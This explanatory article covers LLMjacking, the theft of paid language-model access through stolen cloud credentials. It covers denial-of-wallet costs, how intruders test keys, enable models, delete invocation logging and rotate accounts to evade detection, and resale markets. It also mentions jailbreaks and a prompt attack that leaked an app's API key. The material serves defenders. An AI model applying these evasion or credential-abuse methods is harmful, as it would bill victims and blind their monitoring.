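# LLMjacking and denial of wallet: running AI models on stolen cloud credentials

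## What is LLMjacking, and is it a denial-of-wallet attack?

LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's paid access to a large language model, usually with stolen credentials. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that reads and writes text. Most companies that use one rent access to it. Their programs send text over the internet to a model that a provider hosts, and the model's answer comes back. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell this access directly. The big cloud companies sell it through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and bill it to the same account as the customer's storage and servers.

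Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In May 2024, Anthropic's Claude 2 on Bedrock cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, so a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost two cents. One person typing questions would spend little at that rate, but a script can send thousands an hour.

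The provider determines whom to charge by checking a credential, which is any secret that proves the right to use an account. For a program, this is often an API key, a string sent with every request. The provider doesn't check who is using the key, so anyone with a working key can spend the owner's money. The main limit on that spending is the quota, the maximum number of requests or tokens the provider lets an account use in a given time. Unlike a spending cap, which stops all use once a set sum is reached, a quota limits only the rate of use, so an account at its quota keeps spending at the maximum rate for as long as someone keeps sending requests.

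The cloud security firm Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in May 2024. Brucato's *LLMjacking* (2024) described intruders who took cloud credentials from a server running outdated software and tried them on hosted models, using a script that could check keys for ten AI services. Sysdig found signs that the intruders meant to sell the access while the account owner paid. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) defined the term more loosely as "an attacker obtaining access to an LLM illegally", and described stolen cloud credentials as the usual route but not the only one.

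The word "LLMjacking" echoes cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on hijacked computers and leaves the owner with the bill. In both cases the thief doesn't pay for the computing, so mining that would lose money on rented machines becomes profitable, and an LLMjacker lacks a paying developer's incentive to use tokens sparingly. Unlike a cryptojacker, who has to install software on the victim's machines and keep it running, an LLMjacker need not install anything, because the model already runs on the provider's hardware and the theft consists of ordinary-looking requests. An LLMjacker also gets text rather than cryptocurrency, and must find a use or a buyer for it.

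### How Sysdig arrived at $46,080 a day

The figure that made the term famous is a short piece of arithmetic. Bedrock's initial quota for Claude 2 allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato took the midpoint of the input and output prices, $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. The quota applied separately in each region (a cluster of data centres in one part of the world), and the sum assumes four of them:

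- 500,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in one region
- $8 × 60 × 24 = $11,520 a day in one region
- $11,520 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Brucato presents this as a worst case, and nobody had received such a bill. It is the most an account could run up under the quotas and prices of early 2024 if an attacker kept it at its limits around the clock.

The midpoint price applies if the model generates as many tokens as it receives. If all the traffic were input, the total would be $23,040, and if it were all output, $69,120. Chat traffic is probably toward the low end, since a chat program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. The total is also proportional to the number of regions, and an attacker who used only one could not exceed $11,520.

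The boldest assumption is that attackers use the full quota continuously, which means 2.88 billion tokens a day. Sysdig monitored attackers' requests to Bedrock over several months of 2024 and mostly saw hundreds a day, but on 11 July, 61,000 arrived within three hours. That is about 340 a minute, enough to fill one region's quota of 500,000 tokens a minute if each request averaged roughly 1,500 tokens. So a burst can plausibly reach the quota, but using the full quota in four regions for a whole day is a much stronger assumption.

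Sysdig's September figure of over $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus seems to be the same theoretical maximum, recalculated at a higher price. Sysdig calls it a nearly threefold increase on its first estimate of $46,080, and says in the same post that newer models might cost two to three times as much, which would give $92,160 to $138,240. The later figure therefore rests on the same assumptions as the first, and neither is an observed loss.

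### Denial of wallet before language models

Attacks that run up a usage-based bill are older than hosted language models. The classic denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it stops responding. A cloud application can withstand this attack better by adding servers as traffic rises, but its owner pays for them. In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security blogger and chief security architect at the technology company Unisys, began writing about this weakness. Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, credits Hoff with the term "economic denial of sustainability" for attacks that make the cloud unaffordable for the customer.

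Hoff called ordinary flooding "blunt force trauma" and likened the newer attack to click fraud, the faking of clicks on online advertisements. *OBESEUS* (Fortaine, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network operators, reproduces this passage. *Re: OBESEUS* (Ramasubramanian, 2010) quotes a further passage describing "death by a thousand cuts", in which someone sends legitimate requests, at volumes that may look normal, to drive up the target's computing and storage charges.

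Some network engineers saw no need for the term. *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS* (Donelan, 2009) quotes Roland Dobbins, who called it "a distinction without a difference", since every flood costs its victim money and nobody would care about floods otherwise. Dobbins also observed that click fraud has two motives, earning money for each fake click and exhausting a rival's advertising budget, but the clicks look the same in both cases.

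The later term "denial of wallet" first appeared in a tweet in 2013, according to a security specialist cited in The Daily Swig's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources*. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) formally defined it in *Denial of Wallet* for serverless computing, where a developer uploads small functions and the cloud company runs as many copies as incoming calls require, charging for each call and its running time. They describe the attack as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that financially exhausts the victim.

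They pictured the attacker as a saboteur. In their main example, an established firm sends a trickle of fake traffic to a startup's service. The startup pays for the usage, believes it has found customers, and perhaps borrows to expand before the traffic stops.

They also estimated the cost of such an attack. Their target was a function that shrinks an uploaded photograph to a thumbnail, which took 2.95 seconds with 512 megabytes of memory when they timed it. A network of 1,000 hijacked machines, each calling the function 2,000 times an hour, would make 1.44 billion calls in a 30-day month. At the cloud companies' list prices, that would cost the owner roughly $40,000, or about $28 per million calls. Like Sysdig's estimate, this figure comes from a calculation rather than an actual bill. Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack of this kind.

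The evidence had hardly improved when Dorsett, Mann and colleagues published *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025). They found only ten studies that met their criteria, and they described real-world data on financial impact as exceptionally scarce. They suspect that victims often fail to recognise an attack, which is plausible because the method depends on traffic that looks genuine. For the same reason, nobody can say whether denial of wallet is rare or just hard to detect.

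Attackers need far fewer requests to run up a large bill on a language model, because each request costs much more. At Claude 2's price, a 4,000-token answer cost the account holder 9.6 cents, about 3,500 times as much as one call to the thumbnail function. An attacker could run up $1,000 in charges with about 10,400 such answers, compared with about 36 million thumbnails.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, addresses the problem in its list for LLM applications. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that OWASP widened an earlier entry on denial of service to cover cost as well. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* concerns applications that let users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model to produce an answer. Possible results include outages, economic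 loss and theft of the model by copying its behaviour. One of OWASP's examples is denial of wallet, in which an attacker starts so many operations that the pay-per-use charges become unsustainable for the service's provider.

### Theft or sabotage?

Read literally, the 2021 definition comes close to covering LLMjacking, because the thief deliberately makes many calls to a paid cloud service and this increases the owner's bill. The definition requires the calls to be intentional, but not the damage. In a 2022 poster, however, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett included the attacker's purpose, writing that the attacker targets parts of a cloud application "in order to artificially inflate usage bills". LLMjacking doesn't fit this stricter definition, because the larger bill is a by-product rather than the attacker's aim.

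A thought experiment separates the two. Suppose the provider cancels the whole charge. A saboteur has then failed, while a thief has lost nothing.

Some thieves resell access, typically through a reverse proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the model using credentials the customers never see. The customers want the model's answers. About 95 per cent of the content in the prompts that Sysdig analysed in 2024 was role play, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to waste the owner's money for its own sake. The owner's bill grows as the reseller sells more access, but the reseller would rather the owner didn't look at it, because an owner who does will cancel the key. Such a reseller is Dobbins's first kind of click fraudster, who does it for the income.

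A rival can hurt a company without stealing a credential if the company runs a public chatbot, because every visitor's message becomes a paid request under the company's own key. The rival sends very long inputs, asks for very long outputs, or poses problems that need elaborate reasoning, and discards the answers. *Resource-Intensive Queries*, an entry by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists all three as ways to raise computing costs. It adds that a few heavy queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood of light ones. This is denial of wallet in the strict sense, and it matches OWASP's description of an application that lets its users consume too much. Replacing the key, the obvious remedy against a thief, doesn't help here because the application would use the new key for the rival's requests too, so the company has to limit what each visitor can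 spend.

In the third case, a stolen key leads to a denial of service, whether or not the thief intends it. The thief and the owner share the same quota, so if the thief uses all of it, the owner's programs are refused. Brucato noted in 2024 that attackers could block a company from its models in this way, and MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* mentions exhausted quotas as well as financial cost.

Kelly and colleagues had already pointed out that usage limits on serverless functions turn an attack on the victim's finances into an attack on availability, and the same holds for limits on tokens. Cutting the quota in Sysdig's calculation to a tenth would lower the maximum daily cost from $46,080 to $4,608, but the thief would then need only a tenth of the traffic to lock the owner out.

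LLMjacking is better described as theft of a service, with a denial-of-wallet effect on the owner. Calling it a denial-of-wallet attack obscures what the attacker needs, and therefore where the defender should look first: LLMjacking requires a credential, while a denial-of-wallet attack in the narrower sense requires only a public web page. The looser use of the term, for anything that harms a victim by forcing up a metered bill, is still defensible, because the bill is the same whatever the motive and a spending cap limits the damage in both cases. Dobbins's 2009 objection has some force here.

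The standard catalogues tend to support this view. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts them largely by purpose. In its July 2026 version, Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) means pushing a victim's AI service beyond its normal load "with the intent of increasing the cost of services". Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), formerly Denial of ML Service, means flooding a system to degrade it or shut it down. Their effects overlap, since MITRE lists outages among the possible results of cost harvesting. MITRE also distinguishes cost harvesting from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's AI resources for their own purposes.

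MITRE gives neither label to the catalogue's case study of LLMjacking (AML.CS0030), which follows the intrusion Sysdig reported in 2024. MITRE files the last step under Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000), which covers losses through theft, fraud and the like, and puts the possible cost at thousands of dollars a day. Its separate catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general lists LLMjacking by name as a form of cloud service hijacking. Amazon Web Services also treats it as hijacking, and its *Resource Hijacking* describes an intruder who sells access to models on Bedrock while the account holder pays.

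ATLAS also rates how far each technique has progressed in practice. It rates Cost Harvesting as only "feasible", Denial of AI Service as "demonstrated" and Financial Harm as "realized". The rating for Cost Harvesting fits with Dorsett and colleagues, who found little record of deliberate denial of wallet.

A single weak application can allow more than one of these harms. In another ATLAS case study (AML.CS0016), the website MathGPT sent visitors' maths questions to OpenAI's GPT-3 model and ran the code that came back. One visitor got the site to print its API key and could then have used up the site's budget and added to its bill, which MITRE classifies as Financial Harm. The same visitor also told the application to compute forever, and it hung until its server restarted. MITRE classifies this as Denial of AI Service.

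## How does a stolen credential become a running model?

In the intrusion that Sysdig described in May 2024, the intruders broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a popular framework for building websites, through a flaw that dated from 2021. Brucato reports that they used credentials from the server to enter an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models there.

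The attackers checked what the credentials could do before sending Claude any prompts. Their key-checking script covered AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Bedrock, Azure, ElevenLabs, MakerSuite, Mistral, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Vertex AI. An AWS credential is useless at most of these, so whoever wrote the script presumably had keys from other thefts to check. On Bedrock, the script sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error showed whether the key had access to the model. This check incurred no charge because the model never ran.

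The intruders also checked whether invocation logging was on. AWS's general activity log, CloudTrail, records which key called which model, when, and from what internet address, but not the prompt or the answer. Invocation logging records those if the owner turns it on, so an intruder who finds it on knows that the owner can read every exchange. The script referred to an open-source reverse proxy whose stated policy is to refuse AWS keys with logging on, for the sake of "privacy". During the attack, software that appeared to be this proxy tried to use the models.

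Sysdig had turned on invocation logging to learn as much as it could about the attack, and Brucato calls the arrangement "our setup", so the account was probably a research environment. The case is good evidence of what intruders do, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary victim would notice.

### Where the credentials come from

Old server software is only one source. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with its incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated during the year. Attackers most often got in with an exposed or stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). But Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, so outsiders can't tell what share of the break-ins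 began that way.

Many credentials are public because developers paste keys into their code and then publish it. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* that the security firm Truffle Security had found more than 9,000 AWS key pairs that were both public and still active. Hundreds of them could give an attacker complete administrative control, according to *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (Woollacott, 2026). Such keys work until someone cancels them. Google Cloud told its customers in March that long-lived credentials remain a leading cause of unauthorized access (PPC Land, 2026).

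Entro, a company that sells protection for machine credentials, measured how quickly strangers find a leaked key. It posted working AWS keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit, and recorded every attempt to use them. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Entro used only "a few" AWS environments, so the average probably rests on a small sample. Some attempts may also have been harmless, since security firms search the same sites for leaked keys. Even so, a developer who notices the mistake after half an hour and deletes the post should assume that someone has copied the key.

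Some keys were already public when they became able to run models. Website owners had long put Google API keys in the public code of their pages for features such as embedded maps, because the keys only identified a project for billing. If the owner later enabled Google's Gemini models on the same project, the existing key worked for Gemini too. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Truffle Security had found nearly 3,000 such keys. Google has since begun replacing this type of key.

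Malware on personal computers is another source of stolen credentials. An infostealer copies saved logins, browser data and configuration files from an infected machine, and criminals sell the results in bulk. The login software company Okta examined one collection that a Telegram channel released free on 2 August 2026. It held data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries, including 24 API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter that still worked, or about one for every 245 machines. Sellers give away batches like this to attract subscribers, so the collections they charge for may well contain more.

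Okta found far more session tokens, which a browser stores after login so that the user stays logged in. A thief who loads a session token into another browser can skip the password and multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require at login. The collection contained 561 tokens from Anthropic, of which 164 had not passed their expiry dates. Fewer than 164 may have worked, because a provider can end a session early. There were also 9,213 unexpired tokens from Google, but these cover every Google service, and most of them probably belonged to people who were only reading their email.

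One of the infected computers, in Israel, belonged to someone who had downloaded a copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV that contained an infostealer. The stolen files included the user's ChatGPT session data. An employer can't see a theft from a home computer in its cloud logs, nor can it see a stranger copying a key from a public web page. To detect the theft at this stage, defenders have to scan published code for keys or monitor the collections of stolen data that infostealer operators release.

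A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 stole access tokens, which are login secrets much like session tokens, through a web page posing as a portal for joining a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the genuine AI service and asked them to paste back a block of data from it, The Hacker News reports. The data contained an active access token, so UNC6993 didn't need the password or have to pass the multi-factor check.

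An intruder's first credential may not give access to a model. In Mandiant's cases, intruders searched code, access logs and databases for further credentials, and used accounts with broad permissions to create new ones. UNC6993 entered one cloud system through a misconfigured key for a service account (an account used by a program rather than a person) and used it to reach a model. Another intruder used a stolen GitHub credential to read a company's private code, then exploited a suspected flaw in a web application.

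Muncaster (2026) notes in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that intruders may also attack the software companies use to route requests among several models. Duggan identifies one flaw on Google's list, in the routing program LiteLLM, that let an attacker turn a limited key into an administrator key. Defenders can see more of this wider search than of the original theft, because intruders read secrets and create credentials inside the victim's systems.

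### Testing the key

Entro's planted keys show what happens between finding a credential and using a model. Most of the early requests came from Python scripts, but some came from an ordinary browser, which suggests that someone was exploring by hand. One visitor first checked how much the account was spending, probably to judge what it was worth. Another asked nine times in a row which models were available. The visitors tried to generate text only after such checks, making hundreds of attempts with various models. All of them failed because Entro had restricted the keys.

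The monitoring company Datadog described a similar sequence in October 2026. According to a summary by O RLY CYBER (2026), an account that posts digests of security research, the tools first confirm that an AWS key is active, then list the available models across several regions and send a very short prompt. Some also check whether the AWS account has billing credits.

In Datadog's sequence, the attacker first sends AWS a standard request to find out whose key it is. But Entro never saw that request, and Cabra suspects that attackers avoid it because defenders have learned to watch for it. It's also possible that different groups use different tools. Either way, an alarm on that request alone would miss some intruders.

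The tests leave entries in the activity log. After the 2024 case, Sysdig published a detection rule that flags the error the intruders had deliberately caused. If intruders instead request a tiny but valid answer, the test produces no error and costs almost nothing, so neither that rule nor a budget alert would catch it. Google describes a group that collected companies' AI keys from public code and tested them this way, requesting a single token each time. David (2026), on the blog ByteSizedSecurity, reports that the victim's detection tools missed it.

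### Switching the models on

In 2024, Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before using it. AWS approved some requests automatically and required a short form for others. The intruders Brucato described used models that the account's owner had already enabled. By September, Sysdig was seeing attackers list the available models and request access themselves, and at least one request succeeded. Their attempts to submit the form produced errors in the logs, though, so the procedure may have slowed some of them down.

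A company that has never used AI can therefore be billed for it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Mandiant's 2026 cases, the victim had not activated any AI service before the break-in. David reports that the attackers used stolen keys to switch on services such as Bedrock or the Gemini API and ran up charges within minutes or hours.

The security company Fortinet investigated an AWS case that shows the steps. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) covered the case on 4 September 2026. The attacker had a leaked administrator key with no expiry date. According to Fortinet's analysis, which the security group Red Sky Alliance republished, the attacker created a new user in the account, subscribed that user to models through AWS's online marketplace, and began running them. Because the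 new user has its own credentials, the attacker can carry on if the owner cancels only the leaked key.

An attacker who starts with a key that has fewer permissions may still reach the same position quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a break-in from November 2025 in which an attacker with leaked AWS keys took less than ten minutes to gain an administrator's full powers. The attacker used language models to automate the work and abused Bedrock during the attack.

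Defenders probably have their best chance to catch the attack before the bill grows when the attacker creates an administrator, accepts a marketplace agreement or enables a new model. These actions are rare in most accounts, and each leaves a record under a distinctive name. Attackers sometimes also request a higher quota, which Amazon Web Services logs as a separate event.

Google recommends treating any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical incident, while Fortinet advises against acting on first-time use of Bedrock alone and would wait for a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar IP address. Google's rule works well where a company blocks AI services by default and keeps a list of approved exceptions, because anything off the list is unauthorized. Where any team may start using a model, security staff can't tell from the activation alone whether a colleague or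 an attacker did it. Fortinet's approach would spare them many false alarms, though it also gives a real attacker more time.

Sometimes the victim's project already has a model API enabled, so the attacker doesn't need to turn it on. In *Next vector of unauthorized usage*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes a service account meant only for Google Sheets. The Gemini API was enabled on the same project, and the customer says it accepted the service account's credential without checking for any specific permission. Someone used the credential to run up $17,000 in charges in three hours.

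### Hiding

In early 2024, intruders checked for invocation logging and avoided accounts that had it. By September, Sysdig had seen attackers delete the logging configuration instead. This stops AWS from saving prompts and answers, but CloudTrail still records each call, as well as the deletion itself. An account owner with an alert for that deletion would learn of the intrusion.

A change to the service can also create a gap in monitoring. In 2024 AWS introduced Converse, a new way of sending requests to Bedrock, and Sysdig saw attackers using it within 30 days. They may have chosen it for convenience, since it works the same way with many models. But CloudTrail records Converse calls under a different name, so a defender whose alarms covered only the older type of call would have missed them.

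The log viewer can mislead a defender in other ways. AWS labels model calls "read-only" because they change nothing in the account. Investigators often filter out read-only events to find what an intruder altered, which also hides the stolen model calls. The viewer also goes back only 90 days and shows one region at a time, so someone checking the company's usual region could miss heavy use in another.

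One attacker in Google's report created service accounts, used each one briefly, then deleted it and made another, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". Meanwhile, the attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the activity had cost. Duggan says the attacker rotated accounts to get around rate limits. Rotation would also frustrate a defender who blocks one account at a time, although repeatedly creating and deleting accounts is itself unusual.

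### Heavy use

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests during its months of monitoring. Most came in the burst of 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 came on 24 July, so those two days account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. Some press reports got the dates wrong. CyberInsider, for example, placed all 85,000 requests on 11 July.

Bursts reported since then have been much faster:

| Case | Requests | Duration | Average per second |
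|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 11 July 2024 | 61,000 | 3 hours | 5.6 |
| Google's report, 2026 | over 500,000 | under 8 hours | over 17 |
| Service account meant for Google Sheets | about 1.1 million | 3 hours | 104 |
| Polish taxi-dispatch company, 10 July 2026 | 1,041,183 | 90 minutes | 193 |

The figure of 1.1 million assumes that the rate the customer reported held for the full three hours. The Polish figures come from *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), another victim's post on Google's forum. People post there after something extreme happens, so the table can't show what a typical attack looks like. The rates also depend on how much traffic each provider allowed, so the difference from 2024 may be due as much to higher limits as to more capable attackers.

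An attack at these speeds is conspicuous. The Polish company had almost no traffic before or after the 90 minutes, and about a third of the requests failed, which its owner attributes to the provider's rate limits. Software can easily detect a sudden jump in requests, a wave of refusals and a rising bill. But the whole burst ran from 1:05 to 2:35 a.m. UTC, so an alert to a sleeping employee would have changed little unless something also cut off the key.

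### Why a valid call looks normal

Slower attacks are harder to find. Sysdig's monitoring recorded about 300 requests on an ordinary day. If a company's own programs make 100,000 requests a day, an intruder adding 300 raises the total by 0.3 per cent, which is well within normal variation.

Fortinet notes that a single request made with a stolen but valid AWS identity is indistinguishable from legitimate use. The attack may also involve no malware for a scanner to find.

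The defender has to rely on context instead. A key that belongs to a program should not be used from a web browser, as some of Entro's were, and a company with offices in one country can be suspicious of requests from another. But Okta warns that thieves can route their traffic through other computers to defeat location checks. AWS also sells a service that learns an account's usual behaviour and flags departures from it. That should work better where AI use is steady than where a company's frequent new AI projects keep changing its normal pattern.

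The text of the prompts would often show whether requests were stolen, because a retailer's customer-service program wouldn't be writing role play. But invocation logging is off by default, and a company that has never used a model has had no reason to turn it on. AWS observes that intruders who activate models in such an account don't usually set up logging either. Without those logs, investigators can count the stolen requests and see which models answered them, but they can't read the prompts.

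## Who resells the access, and who uses it?

The early evidence of a trade in stolen model access was indirect. Sysdig took the reverse proxy in the May 2024 intrusion as a sign that the intruders meant to sell access. The proxy would have let them serve other people, but it wasn't proof that anyone paid, since a group of friends sharing stolen keys could have run the same program.

### How a reseller works

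A customer pays the reseller, usually through a website or a chat channel, and receives a key issued by the reseller. The customer enters this key in their software and replaces the provider's internet address with the reseller's. For each request, the reseller's proxy checks the customer's balance, sends the request to the provider using a real credential from its pool, returns the answer and deducts the tokens used. If the provider refuses one credential, the proxy can try another, so the customer may never notice that an owner has cancelled a credential.

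Free software handles most of the work of reselling access. Unit 42, the threat research and incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found many resellers running one-api or its offshoot new-api. These programs rotate the credentials, bill the customers and route requests among models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services, 11 of which used programs of this kind. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of new-api. Most of these downloads presumably have nothing to do with theft, since a company can use the program to share its own keys among its staff.

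The pool constantly needs new keys because owners and providers cancel existing ones. Muncaster reports that, according to Google, some groups break in and steal access, while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool it and resell it.

A case from October 2026 may show what happens to stolen keys before they are sold. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows two corporate keys that attackers took from a hacked software company. Someone tested both within half an hour of the theft. For days afterwards, one program used the two keys about a minute apart, between 14 and 120 times a day, apparently just to confirm that they still worked. Four days after the first test, heavy use of one key began, with about 800,000 calls to Bedrock within thirty hours.

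Read and McCarthy, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, think that "LLM Brokers" encourage such thefts by making them easy to turn into money. The activity they describe doesn't include a sale, and a single group could have done all of it, though the quiet days would also fit a thief looking for a buyer.

### What people did with the access

Invocation logs are the best record of what users wanted, and the published ones come from accounts that researchers were watching. In Sysdig's 2024 sample, about 95 per cent of the content was role play, most of it sexual. About 80 per cent of the prompts were in English and 10 per cent in Korean. One user uploaded a picture of a puzzle and asked for help getting a perfect score.

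Another user had a model write a script that would repeatedly send Claude 3 Opus the opening of a conversation and save the replies. The script discarded any reply that contained a refusal or the letters "AI". The user was probably collecting human-sounding text, perhaps to train another model. The script sent its requests to a reverse proxy instead of directly to Amazon.

One user, a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a degree project on a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Amazon and other companies had restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig believes the student reached Claude through a bot hosted abroad that used stolen credentials to pass on the prompts. If so, the student may have been an ordinary customer who didn't know about the theft.

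The 95 per cent figure may not hold for stolen access in general. Sysdig could read prompts only from intruders who hadn't checked whether logging was on, so the sample leaves out more careful resellers, whose customers may have wanted other things.

Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes an experiment from the same summer. Permiso, another cloud security company, had seen several clients lose keys, but none had turned on logging, so it couldn't tell what the thieves wanted. On 25 June 2024 it put a working AWS key in a file on GitHub, with logging turned on in the account. Strangers tried the key within minutes, and attempts to reach Bedrock came from twelve networks over the next six weeks.

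AWS noticed the exposed key on the first day and warned Permiso, which left it in place. On 1 August AWS restricted the key under a policy that didn't yet cover Bedrock. One user's traffic rose sharply on 5 August, and AWS blocked the use of Bedrock about 35 hours later, which was 42 days after the first misuse.

Over two days, the models answered more than 75,000 requests, almost all from one internet address in Moldova and almost all sexual. Permiso concluded that a role-play chat service was using Permiso's key to pass its users' conversations to the models. The operator used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. Permiso couldn't identify the service. It found nearly every character name it searched for on one public role-play site, but anyone could have copied characters from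 there.

At two cents each, the price of a short exchange on Claude 2, 75,000 requests would cost roughly $1,500, or $750 a day. The actual cost depended on the model and the length of the conversations, but it was probably far below Sysdig's worst case of $46,080 a day.

By 2026, reports describe a wider range of users. Unit 42 says many customers are developers looking for cheap access. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 unofficial services they studied in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of these papers came from institutions in places such as China, where the model providers restrict access. Nobody has shown that those services ran on stolen keys, and the researchers who used them may have had no official way to buy access.

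Some buyers may want the access for distillation, which means training a model on a very large number of a stronger model's answers. Read and McCarthy say distillation adds to the demand for stolen access, and two of the companies hacked in October, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed their break-ins on it.

Attackers also use stolen access in cyberattacks. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes malware that queries a model while running on a victim's computer. Attackers have reasons besides cost to use someone else's account, because providers close accounts they link to such activity and payments leave a trail for investigators. David quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

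### Four sellers in 2026

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, traced how one business obtained access to AI models and resold it. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. The attackers were looking for model servers that companies run themselves and have left open to the internet without a password. Machines linked to a site called silver.inc tested the servers, on average two to eight hours after scanners had found them. The site offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

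The 35,000 sessions were attacks on Pillar's honeypots, not sales, and Pillar attributes much of the traffic in late January to a separate campaign against servers that connect models to company files and tools. Open servers also can't easily account for silver.inc's whole catalogue, because a company that runs its own server usually runs a model anyone can download, not one like Claude. Pillar lists unprotected company chatbots among the targets, and some of these pass requests to a paid model at the company's expense. Without a source like that, or stolen keys, silver.inc couldn't have supplied models that only their developers and the big cloud companies host.

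Unit 42 describes a trade in model access run by Chinese-language resellers, which it calls transfer stations. Many advertise on marketplaces such as Taobao, where one seller offered Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan. Customers buy credits that work only with the reseller that sold them. Unit 42 has seen attackers connect stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes. It also traced malicious requests to servers running new-api, one of which hosted a shopfront listing models and prices. These findings are much stronger evidence of resale than Sysdig had in 2024. Unit 42 says many operators turn to stolen credentials but doesn't say what share do, so a particular station may get its access another way.

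Jet Night sells subscriptions for about $60 a month and advertises unlimited access to leading models, according to SecurityLab's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026), a Russian news report. Google believes the service relies on stolen keys and links it to one victim's bill of nearly $1 million.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report for Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that collects the $100 bonus credits AWS gives away and uses them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. The service's operators accidentally exposed a page of their system, which showed nearly 900 active users. Another service, Ecomagent.in, attributes its low prices to startup credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. Okta says that such sellers use bots to register fake accounts in bulk and pool the credits.

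| Seller | Offer | Reported supply | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | 40–60% off | Unprotected servers | The server's owner, in lost computing capacity or in fees to a model provider |
| Transfer stations | A fraction of the official price | Often stolen keys | The account owner |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, "unlimited" | Stolen keys, Google believes | The account owner |
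| Poison Claude | Cheap access to Claude | AWS bonus credits | The company that gave the credits |

If Okta is right about Poison Claude's supply, Poison Claude defrauds the company that hands out the credits rather than using another customer's account, so it isn't LLMjacking in the usual sense. No customer gets an unexpected bill that would reveal the fraud, so the company has to find the fake accounts itself.

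### Why resale is profitable

Unit 42 points out that a reseller paying the official price can't profitably sell below it. At silver.inc's discounts, $100 of usage at list price sells for $40 to $60. A seller who paid list price would lose $40 to $60 on that sale, while one with stolen access keeps almost all of the payment after paying for the credentials and servers.

The gap between the subscription price and the model charges can be even wider for an unlimited plan. At two cents per exchange, $60 covers 3,000 exchanges a month, or 100 a day, and a program can send that many in minutes. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover $1 million in model charges. If the victim pays for the tokens, even a few hundred subscribers bring in a profit.

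Reselling free credits leaves a thinner margin. Kirk reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent in this market, so a $100 credit sells for only $10 to $30. Resellers profit if creating each fake account costs less than that, which would explain why they automate sign-ups. Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses in a month at one AI video company that offered free trials.

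A low price is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove theft. The seller may be using free credits or cheating the customer instead of an account owner.

### What the buyer gets

A reseller can cheat customers by charging for an expensive model and answering with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues tested three unofficial services that each sold eight models. They used a "fingerprinting" program, which sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 per cent), the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one on sale. Two services, for example, sold GPT-5 but gave answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

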